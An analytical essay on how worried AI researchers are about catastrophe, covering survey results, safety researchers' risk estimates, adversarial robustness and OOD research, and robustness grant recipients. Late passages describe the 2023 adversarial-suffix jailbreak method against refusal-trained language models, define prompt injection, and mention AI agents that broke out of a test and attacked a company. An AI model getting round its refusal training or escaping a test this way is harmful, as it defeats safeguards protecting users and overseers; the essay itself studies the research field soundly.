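The doubling of the median also exaggerates how much more worried researchers had become. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent as soon as half of them answer 10 or higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share who did so in 2023 ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question. In 2024 it was 51 per cent across the three wordings combined. The mean for the general question, which does not jump in this way, rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

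Also, rather few respondents gave answers near the median. On the 2022 question about an extremely bad outcome, 25 per cent answered zero, 48 per cent answered 10 per cent or more, and only about a quarter answered something in between. The means are much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high estimates. In 2024, 26 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25 per cent or higher.

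The median chance researchers gave to extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5 per cent between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2059 to 2047. The median chance of extinction or disempowerment rose only in the next survey, when the expected date moved another five years earlier, to 2042.

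Many respondents were both worried and optimistic. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, 68 per cent thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Researchers who took the risk seriously also disagreed about what to do. In 2024, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 per cent said slower and 29 per cent preferred the current speed. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

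### How many support safety work without expecting disaster?

The totals do not show how many of the 72 per cent who wanted more safety research in 2024 were also among the 51 per cent who put the risk at 10 per cent or more. But if the two questions drew on similar people, between 21 and 49 per cent of respondents wanted more safety research while putting the risk below 10 per cent. The lower figure assumes that everyone who put the risk at 10 per cent or more wanted more safety research (72 − 51 = 21). The upper figure assumes that everyone who put it below 10 per cent did (100 − 51 = 49).

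Between a fifth and a half of the researchers surveyed therefore supported more safety work while putting the risk below 10 per cent. Some of them would still count as worried about catastrophe, since a 5 per cent chance of human extinction is not negligible.

The 2019 survey may offer a starker example. Grace cites a 2022 article by Zhang and others in which the median answer to a similar question about an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. That article probably reports the forecasting part of the 2019 survey. If so, about two thirds of the researchers surveyed wanted more safety research even though the group's median estimate of the risk was that low.

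All this assumes that the people who answered resemble those who did not. In 2024 AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent replied. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in *Scientific American*, questioned whether the previous survey leaned towards alarm. People who fear AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

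Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, discussed how large this bias might be in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results. He considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. Suppose that 18 per cent of worried researchers reply and 6 per cent of unworried ones do. If 40 of 100 respondents are worried, they would represent about 222 worried researchers, and the other 60 would represent 1,000 unworried ones. The true share of worried researchers would then be about 18 per cent instead of 40, which is much lower but still nearly a fifth of the profession.

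The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a check for participation bias in the 2023 survey, which found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This offers some reassurance, but the opinions of people who did not respond are unknown. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, a third of respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of the non-respondents they checked. Less experienced researchers worried more in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, so a similar imbalance in that survey would have raised its risk estimate.

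The 2024 survey probably also under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because their employers now publish less at the conferences and in the journals from which AI Impacts drew its sample. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers tended to be more concerned than academics, so this would bias the survey in the other direction, by an unknown amount.

### When a part comes out larger than the whole

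The 2022 results show how much wording can change these answers. The original question was about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Grace later thought this was ambiguous, because respondents might count something far milder than extinction, so she added two questions that were more explicit. One was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, by any route. The other was about the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's failure to control AI.

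The median answer was 5 per cent for AI destroying humanity by any route and 10 per cent for AI destroying humanity because humans lost control of it. These can't both be right, because the first outcome includes the second and so must be at least as likely.

Grace explains that different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily made this mistake. She also suspects that the gap arose because the median was so close to the divide between answers of 5 and 10 per cent. For example, if five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, the median is 5. If another five give the same answers but with a 10 in place of the 5, the median is 10. The wording may also have had a real effect. People often judge an event more likely when someone names a believable cause for it, and "failure to control AI" suggests how the event could happen in a way that "future AI advances" does not.

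Other changes in wording made less difference. The mean answer to the 2023 question was 14.4 per cent when it covered only the next 100 years, a figure cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and 16.2 per cent when it had no time limit. In the *FAQ* about its methods, AI Impacts says that it asked everyone who completed the survey about the subject in two different ways, using four questions in all, and that three of the four medians were 5 per cent and the other was 10. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a typical answer is around 5 or 10 per cent, but which of the two depends on the question.

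Forecasts of when AI will arrive varied much more with how the question was asked. In 2022, respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year expected high-level machine intelligence in 29 years, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability expected it in 46. In 2024, respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and their estimates of extinction deserve at least as much caution.

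Estimates change most when the disaster is defined differently. In late 2025 a group at MIT questioned 272 experts, including policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, over three rounds in which they saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The MIT result therefore provides very little evidence about extinction, and it would be a mistake to list it with extinction estimates.

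### Three per cent name extinction unprompted

When a University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what concerned them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher could see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still name another concern first.

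Both results can be true of the same people, because an open question about someone's main concern records only one concern. Someone who is certain that fake videos will damage elections, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, may well write "misinformation", which is already happening. All 4,000 could hold both views without any of them naming existential risk.

The open question also measures what comes to mind, while a probability question prompts people to consider catastrophe. A vision researcher who has never thought about extinction still has to write a number. They may think zero looks overconfident and write 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Open questions can therefore miss concerns that people hold but don't think to mention, while answers to probability questions can look more considered than they are.

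A third kind of question comes between these two. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts listed several scenarios for the next 30 years, and respondents said how much concern each deserved:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as fake videos | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, authoritarian rulers control populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% each |
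| A powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |
| AI that causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Respondents did not have to pick a single top concern, and nearly half considered an AI with the wrong goals a serious one. But the order of concerns fits the University College London result, in that researchers think first of the harm people may do with AI.

An open-ended survey question is in one respect a better test of whether engineering work leads people to fear catastrophe than a question that names the risk. A danger that researchers mention only when prompted is unlikely to have guided their choice of topic. On that reading, perhaps a few per cent of AI researchers would raise extinction unprompted, and many more would agree that it is possible if asked.

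More recent surveys have found the same priorities. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a comparison of AI practitioners with the public, found inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns, as the Pew Research Center had in 2025. But only 33 per cent of the practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56 per cent of Pew's experts. "AI expert" evidently covers groups with quite different outlooks, so survey results can depend as much on who answers as on how the questions are worded.

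The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked a company. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Most thought the main dangers were how people used AI and its effects on society. Almost four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) seems to describe the same survey, but puts the share who wanted to slow or stop it at over half. A press survey of 103 people can't establish a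 trend, and respondents could call a risk plausible while giving it only a 3 per cent chance.

### How worried are safety researchers themselves?

One would expect people who work on AI safety to be more worried than AI researchers in general, and mostly they are. But their estimates differ enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gathers figures from well-known people, and the news site SMARTmania adds more in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Some of these people had links to the argument about catastrophe long before they gave these estimates. The table lists one such link for each person, not necessarily the first:

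| Person | Estimated chance of catastrophe | One early link to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Co-wrote a paper on catastrophic risk in 2010 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Above 80% | Took advice to enter AI from Bastian Stern, later of Open Philanthropy, before his robustness papers |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | Debated strategy with MIRI in 2013 |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Almost certainly worked on MIRI's mathematics by 2013 |
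| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Debated strategy with MIRI in 2013 |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Found LessWrong at 14 |

These six all had early contact with the argument, or with people close to it, but evidently did not reach a common estimate. Hendrycks and Amodei both promoted the engineering framing, but Hendrycks's estimate is at least three times Amodei's.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that the numbers are not strictly comparable, because some people mean extinction, others permanent disempowerment, and others any existential catastrophe. Estimates also depend on how fast a person expects AI to develop and how well they expect institutions to respond. The people on such lists are also famous, some of them partly because they say alarming things.

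Nanda considers his own minimum estimate of 10 per cent absurdly high. It is also the median answer among ordinary conference authors in the 2024 survey. The estimates of the least worried safety researchers therefore overlap with those in the middle of the wider profession. The two groups differ more in what they do about the problem, since Nanda works on it full time and most of the conference authors presumably do not.

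Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded video interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has so far released 12. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her, since an AI lab pays her salary.

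FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published 17 longer interviews with people in the field, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). The interviewer encouraged participants to reason from their own views of the world instead of deferring to others, a sensible precaution in a small field where many people may rely on the same few colleagues' opinions. But the questions largely presupposed the danger. One was about how people had averted catastrophe in an imagined future, and another was about which research would reduce existential risk the most. Such questions can reveal disagreements over strategy, but they are not well suited to identifying safety researchers who think the risk is negligible.

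No published survey seems to break down its risk estimates by how respondents entered the field. AI Impacts already surveys enough researchers to compare those who came to safety through robustness or reward design with those who came through effective altruism. It would only need to add a question about their route into the field and another about what they believed when they started. Answers to the second question would depend on memory and could be unreliable, but they would still add to what is known now.

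## Did robustness and out-of-distribution research stay indifferent to catastrophe?

Surveys of AI researchers mix people from every branch of machine learning. Thousands of people in adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection have worked on the kind of problem Amodei and colleagues wanted researchers to take up. If such work tends to make people worry about catastrophe, some of that worry should appear in these two fields' publications.

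### How adversarial robustness grew

Research on adversarial robustness began before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Spammers had been disguising emails to get past filters for years, and security researchers had studied their methods. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted a paper in which they changed photographs of a school bus and a white dog too slightly for a person to notice, and their neural network confidently labelled both as ostriches. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues soon offered an explanation and a quick way to make such images.

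In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) traced what followed using a map of the scientific literature from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which groups papers into clusters by their citation links. Three clusters, with 6,154 papers in total, were largely about robustness. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. The three clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew much faster from around 2017.

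*Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, was published a year before the take-off but doesn't seem to have been its main cause. The two most cited papers in the robustness clusters are Szegedy's and Goodfellow's. *Concrete Problems* is in a different cluster, about AI risk and the future, where it is the second most cited work after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Robustness researchers may still have cited it often, but most of its links were evidently to other kinds of work.

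Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept an unfiltered list of papers on adversarial examples. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the total at more than 1,000. The list had 13,697 papers when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to *New pages*, a notice from the Waseda University research group that now continues it.

### A game with fixed rules

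Much of this work followed the same few rules, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, set out and criticised. The attacker receives an ordinary image x with the correct label y, and may add any change δ whose size is no more than a fixed limit ε. Under one common measure of size, this means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The attacker looks for the change that most increases the model's loss L, which is its penalty for a wrong answer:

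δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A program works out which way to nudge each pixel to increase the model's loss, nudges them all, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The researcher runs it on every image in a test set and reports how many the model still classifies correctly.

Limiting the size of the change makes the game easy to score, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat and nobody has to check the label by hand. Goodfellow and his colleagues had meant this to be a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder ones.

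Work on adversarial examples settled into a routine in which someone proposed a defence, ran a standard attack against it and published a better score, and then someone else found a stronger attack and the score collapsed. Gilmer and colleagues noted that three papers by Carlini and others had shown 18 defences to be weaker than reported. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he and three colleagues had just spent two months breaking 13 more. Finding the worst possible change to an input is computationally intractable in general, so a defence can look strong merely because the attack was poor. Some papers even reported that a model held up better against a more powerful attacker than a weaker one, which makes no sense because the more powerful attacker can always copy the weaker one.

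OOD detection acquired its own routine in 2016 from Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier gives a probability to each class it knows, and Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest of these as a measure of how familiar the input is:

s(x) = max p(k | x), taken over all classes k

The system flags any input whose score falls below a threshold. If a network trained only on cats and dogs gives 0.98 to a clear photograph of a cat and 0.60 to a photograph of a lorry, a system with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the cat and flag the lorry. The method often fails because networks can give high scores to inputs unlike their training data, but it was a good baseline because it left plenty of room for improvement.

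To compare methods, researchers train a network on one collection of images, then test it on a mix of images from that collection and another. They measure how often a familiar image gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one, which would be 50 per cent by guessing. Later researchers tried other formulas for the score s, or showed the network odd inputs during training to make it less sure of them. A newcomer could contribute with two public image collections and a new formula.

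The growth of out-of-distribution research is harder to measure. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because researchers use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning, and their robustness clusters are mostly about deliberate attacks.

### What reasons do the papers give?

Robustness researchers mostly wrote about security. One paper that Gilmer and colleagues quote called small changes to an input a "major security concern in real-world applications". Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios used to support this claim and considered whether a real attacker in each one would bother with a tiny change to the input.

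| Scenario | What a real attacker would more likely do |
|---|---|
| Altering a stop sign to make driverless cars crash | Knock the sign over or put a bag over it |
| Getting malware past a detector | Rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working |
| Impersonating someone at a checkpoint | Wear a disguise good enough to fool the guard as well |
| Avoiding fines from traffic cameras | Cover the number plate with fake mud or a reflective spray |
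| Making a cash machine misread a cheque | Forge the cheque in the usual way |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no real product or system for which an attacker needed a change that nobody could detect. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers put up with it. Many defences also made the model worse at classifying ordinary images, so an attacker who submitted ordinary images until the model misclassified one would succeed more easily against the defended model.

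Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for images of handwritten digits, one that nobody had broken under the standard rules. They drew a straight line at a random angle across each digit. A person could still read the digit, but the lines fooled the model after a median of six tries.

Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, partly disagreed. He thought security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that research on small changes could be useful basic science. Still, later papers repeated the main complaint. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) objects that researchers still mostly attack models in isolation, with full access to their workings and with invisible changes. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, repeats the 2018 criticism but points to newer work that drops the limit on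 the size of changes or gives the attacker less information.

Evidence from industry is more favourable to the field. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about the six most studied kinds of attack. All six could apply to systems in use, although researchers often assumed that attackers knew more than they usually would. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), however, suggests that ordinary security measures can deal with much of the danger.

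The scenarios that Gilmer and colleagues collected do not include extinction, but their criticism makes that omission harder to interpret. Researchers who mainly wanted to protect cars or cash machines would have studied different attacks, so the security problem described at the start of a paper often can't have guided the work. Researchers may also have left their actual reasons out of the paper.

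Victoria Krakovna, for example, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with extinction. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, published on the institute's website, Krakovna (2017) described that year's attacks on machine learning systems, and the danger she named was that driverless cars might fail to recognise pedestrians. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems* in their 2016 paper, but their main example was a medical system that makes a confident wrong diagnosis. Someone who read only these two texts would not guess at any connection with worries about extinction.

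Silence about catastrophe was also normal at the time. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk at length. One reason they gave was that computer scientists did not customarily write about the harm a new technology might do.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many robustness or OOD papers mention catastrophic or existential risk. The 13,697 papers on Carlini's list would be a good place to start, but a simple word search would mislead because machine learning researchers use "catastrophic forgetting" for a network's loss of old skills as it learns new ones. The higher-scoring titles in the August 2026 part of the Waseda list include one with the word "catastrophic", *Catastrophic Learning: A New Attack Vector on Continual Learning Networks*,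 which is almost certainly a play on that phrase. None of those titles mentions extinction or existential risk, but readers can rarely tell from a title why someone did the work.

The labels others give this research are no better a guide to whether researchers worried about catastrophe. Toner and Acharya counted adversarial examples as AI safety. Another CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust*, includes adversarial attacks among 18 clusters relevant to "trustworthy AI", along with privacy, fairness and speech recognition.

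The available evidence suggests that robustness and out-of-distribution researchers published as if catastrophe had nothing to do with their work. A few certainly worried about it, but there is no sign that the worry spread through either field's papers.

### Why the worry did not travel with the methods

A doctoral student can raise a model's accuracy on adversarially altered images from 50 to 52 per cent without any opinion about what AI will be like in 2040. The formula for the attack contains an image, a label and a limit on how much the image can change, and none of these depends on whether AI will become more intelligent than its designers. She may work on the problem for five years without needing the argument about catastrophe to answer any of her research questions.

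Peer review probably strengthens this tendency. A reviewer can quickly check whether a new method beats the last one, but will find it much harder to judge a claim that the method will matter for superhuman systems. Including that claim also gives the reviewer another thing to object to. Authors have little reason to attack their own defences very hard, because a successful attack may leave them with nothing to publish. Gilmer and colleagues saw the large number of papers on small changes as a sign of how much clear, measurable rules encourage follow-up work.

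Some funders of this research had aims other than preventing catastrophe. Companies wanted better spam filters for commercial reasons. In 2019 DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a programme on protecting AI systems from deception, which required researchers to think about enemy forces but not rogue machines. Other funders did have catastrophe in mind. One was Open Philanthropy, and Toner and Acharya partly based their definition of safety research, which includes robustness, on the example topics for its fellowship for AI students. But a student could do the same experiment for either kind of funder, so taking a grant did not require her to have a view on catastrophe.

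She was also unlikely to hear the argument from colleagues. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who worried about existential risk had built their own intellectual world outside the universities.

### Do the motives matter?

One could argue that researchers' views on catastrophe don't matter. A safety researcher can use a good adversarial attack without knowing what its inventor thinks about extinction, and a funder that judges researchers by their motives may miss better work by people with different ones.

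Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to put a number on this. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), he estimated how much academics contribute to the safety of very advanced AI while trying to do something else. He began with between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplied by the share of their work that might be relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

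C is the share of AI work aimed at improving capabilities, and S is the share aimed at short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with very advanced systems. Robustness work can count towards either C or S, since a model that noise can break is both less capable and unsafe. Leech assumed that a unit of this work was worth 80 per cent less than one aimed directly at the problem.

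Even so, he concluded that academics might contribute about as much as the researchers linked to effective altruism, because there are far more academics. A round-up of the effective altruism group's work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. If there are 90,000 academics and each counts for a fifth as much, the two groups are about level when 0.6 per cent of the academics' work is relevant (90,000 × 0.006 × 0.2 = 108).

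That may be a higher bar than it sounds. Toner and Acharya found eight safety clusters, covering interpretability and reward learning as well as robustness, that together held about 0.8 per cent of the AI papers in the map. The three robustness clusters held 0.3 per cent. About three quarters of the work in all eight clusters would need to help with very advanced systems to reach 0.6 per cent. Leech counts more kinds of work as relevant, including parts of game theory and fairness, so the true share could be higher. He had little confidence in his own figures and warned readers not to trust the averages.

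SL matters most because it multiplies everything else. Leech acknowledged that SL would be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety were two different kinds of problem. One commenter thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that Leech was roughly right, but said that alignment probably "requires really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. Another pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because universities employ so many zoologists.

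Adversarial robustness is a small test of how well results on one problem carry over to others. Goodfellow and his colleagues had hoped that a solution to their toy problem would help with other problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions essentially trained a model on what the test measured, and they did not seem to work against other kinds of attack. If a defence against small changes to a picture fails when someone draws a straight line across it, there is reason to be cautious about expecting that defence to protect the objectives of a superhuman machine. Hendrycks and Mazeika relied on a similar analogy when they filled in their X-Risk Sheet for adversarial training.

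A field whose members don't think about catastrophe may also leave out the problems that matter most for preventing it. OOD detection, for example, looks for unfamiliar inputs. Someone who fears a deceptive AI has a different problem, because the input may look normal while the system gives its usual answer for a new and dangerous reason. An image researcher who wants a better score on two public datasets has no particular reason to think of this problem. A few researchers have worked on it, mainly at the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, both non-profits concerned with catastrophic risk. Their approach, "mechanistic anomaly detection", looks for unusual reasons inside the model. *Slightly Aspirational AGI Safety research landscape*, a survey of the field on a safety forum, describes it as clearly related to robustness but importantly different.

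The objection is easy to overstate, because researchers can recognise that they have picked the wrong problem without believing in extinction risk. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, criticised the focus on small changes to inputs on security grounds. But reviewers were still making the same complaint five years later, and Toner and Acharya suspected that the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn attention away from related problems.

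### Robustness in 2026

The strongest case for ignoring motives came from a change in the systems. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues attacked language models that companies had trained to refuse harmful requests. Their program searched for a string of characters that, when added to a request, made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The method was like the earlier attack on images, but it changed characters instead of pixels. Strings they found using freely available models often worked on commercial ones too, just as an adversarial image made for one classifier often fools another.

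People who test language models have inherited ten years of techniques from researchers who mostly worked on images. The attacks have carried over better than the defences, so the earlier work helps more with finding faults than with fixing them.

The flow of papers has not slowed. The continuation of Carlini's list had collected 2,806 more by 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month. Waseda University selects them with a program trained on the original list, and its low threshold admits some papers on related subjects, so the totals are only roughly comparable with Carlini's. The August 2026 titles include many about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Some reuse the older vocabulary, such as *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional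 Bounds and Safety Persistence*. Others are still about traffic signs and malware detectors, two of the scenarios that Gilmer and colleagues criticised in 2018.

AI companies also work on robustness. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists it among the groups in OpenAI's Safety Systems division, separately from the company's alignment team. Some people who entered safety because they worried about advanced AI are unhappy about the newcomers. *Slightly Aspirational AGI Safety research landscape* calls it "super lame" that others were "co-opting language from AI safety", and describes most of the resulting work as poor, though it says some of the research on jailbreaks might be useful. Several of the August 2026 titles contain the phrase "safety alignment", which seems to mean training a model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers behind those papers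 may have thought no more about extinction than those who altered stop signs in 2018.

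## Which engineering-first researchers later took catastrophic risk seriously?

Researchers rarely mention extinction in robustness papers, but they can express their opinions in essays, talks and open letters. An individual's record can also establish whether they worried about catastrophe before they began the engineering work. Starting from a list that somebody drew up earlier for another purpose helps avoid picking only people who became known for their alarm.

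In about 2021, Open Philanthropy funded at least 11 academics to research adversarial robustness, two years before many AI researchers spoke publicly about extinction. In doing so, it unintentionally created a list of engineering-first researchers.

### Eleven grants for robustness research

The largest grant was $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Madry of MIT. Open Philanthropy described his research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety" and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. It described most of the other grants in nearly the same words. Madry, Ludwig Schmidt and Dimitris Tsipras were already working on adversarial robustness before they were funded. They had co-written the adversarial training paper for which Hendrycks and Mazeika later filled in an X-Risk Sheet.

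The grants with clear dates are from January to August 2021. Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* covers the earliest, to Cihang Xie. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Robin Jia's grant to August and includes out-of-distribution generalization among his topics. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* gives the same month for Santurkar's grant. The 11 grants totaled about $5 million.

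The table shows whether each person signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

| Researcher | University | Grant | Signed | Unknown | Grant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | | ✓ | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | | ✓ | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | | ✓ | Open Philanthropy |
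| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | | ✓ | Longterm Wiki |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | | ✓ | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | | ✓ | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | ✓ | | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | | ✓ | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | | ✓ | Open Philanthropy |
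| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | ✓ | | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | | ✓ | Open Philanthropy |

Song and Xie both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Two out of 11 is a minimum, because "unknown" doesn't mean a person refused to sign. A thorough search of everyone's talks and interviews would probably fill some of the gaps.

Even the two signatures don't show that anyone changed their mind. It is unclear what Song and Xie thought about catastrophe before 2021, and the statement is a single sentence that gives no reasons. They may have become worried during their research, after ChatGPT appeared, or long before either.

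The list also has some biases, most of which would make worry look more common among robustness researchers than it is. Open Philanthropy may have preferred people who sympathised with its aims. Catherine Olsson investigated at least eight of the grants, some with a colleague, so her contacts and taste may have had a good deal of influence. At least five grants went to early-career researchers, and less experienced researchers worried more in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Recipients also had some reason to be polite about a worry that motivated their funding. A fair test would compare recipients with similar researchers who never received such a grant, but nobody seems to have done this.

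### What the recipients did next

Some of the recipients stayed in robustness research. Brendel, who was leading a research group in Tübingen, co-wrote *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which offers a way to catch weak tests of a defence. The researcher modifies the defended network so that any correct attack must succeed against it. If the attack still fails, the attack is faulty and the defence's good score means little. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this check. Weak tests are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a defence, whether or not they worry about extinction.

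Hein was also still supervising robustness research in Tübingen in 2026. One of his doctoral students describes, on the homepage chs20, research on models that handle both images and text and freelance work for OpenAI testing the safety of its most advanced models. A robustness student can now do useful work for a leading AI company without changing subject or holding any view on catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy later recommended another $343,235 for Raghunathan's work on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon, where she had become a professor. It also recommended another $114,000 for Xie, mostly to support two graduate students. Open Philanthropy worried about catastrophe and evidently valued their work enough to fund more of it, but the grants are better evidence of the funder's beliefs than of the researchers'.

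Madry's early public remarks used the language of engineering. In a Robohub interview from before the grant, he compared AI to a sharp knife, which is useful but which people have to learn to handle safely. A knife can cause serious injury, but it has no aims of its own and doesn't resist control, so the comparison fits the group of beliefs that Field called "AI as controllable tool". However, Madry gave the interview before the arrival of the language models that changed other researchers' minds, so it is poor evidence of his later views.

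Madry later led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board. Neither appointment establishes what they believe, because a person may take a safety post out of fear of extinction, interest in the technical problems, or a belief that a company should test its products properly.

Song's group has moved towards studying the dangers of capable language models. In 2025 it released CyberGym, a test in which a model looks for known security flaws in about a thousand programs. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, November 2025) reports that the best model had found about 13 per cent of the flaws when the group wrote its paper. A newer model found 66 per cent within 30 attempts. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since extra attempts raise the score, but an attacker can also try repeatedly and easily tell when an attempt has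 worked. This research is consistent with Song's signature, though it would be worth doing for ordinary security reasons.

### How much does a signature show?

Ian Goodfellow, who helped explain adversarial examples, and Sharon Li, who works on out-of-distribution detection, also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Their signatures are good evidence that concern reached senior people in robustness and out-of-distribution research, but not of how common it was.

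Chris Olah and John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and whose early views are hard to establish, also signed. They probably took extinction seriously in 2023, but their signatures don't show whether they already did in 2016, when *Concrete Problems* left extinction out.

Signing is also weaker evidence than it appears. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed and then wrote something close to a retraction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". If a careful reader can sign a one-sentence statement without meaning to endorse the part about extinction, other signatories may have done the same. The best evidence comes from people who have explained their views at length.

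### Nicholas Carlini and the GPT-2 dinner

Nicholas Carlini, who spent much of his career breaking defences against adversarial examples, later came to take catastrophic risk seriously. In 2025 he wrote several long essays about how his opinions had changed. Because he isn't one of the 11 grant recipients and is unusually willing to write about himself, his case can help explain how a robustness researcher comes to worry, but not how often it happens.

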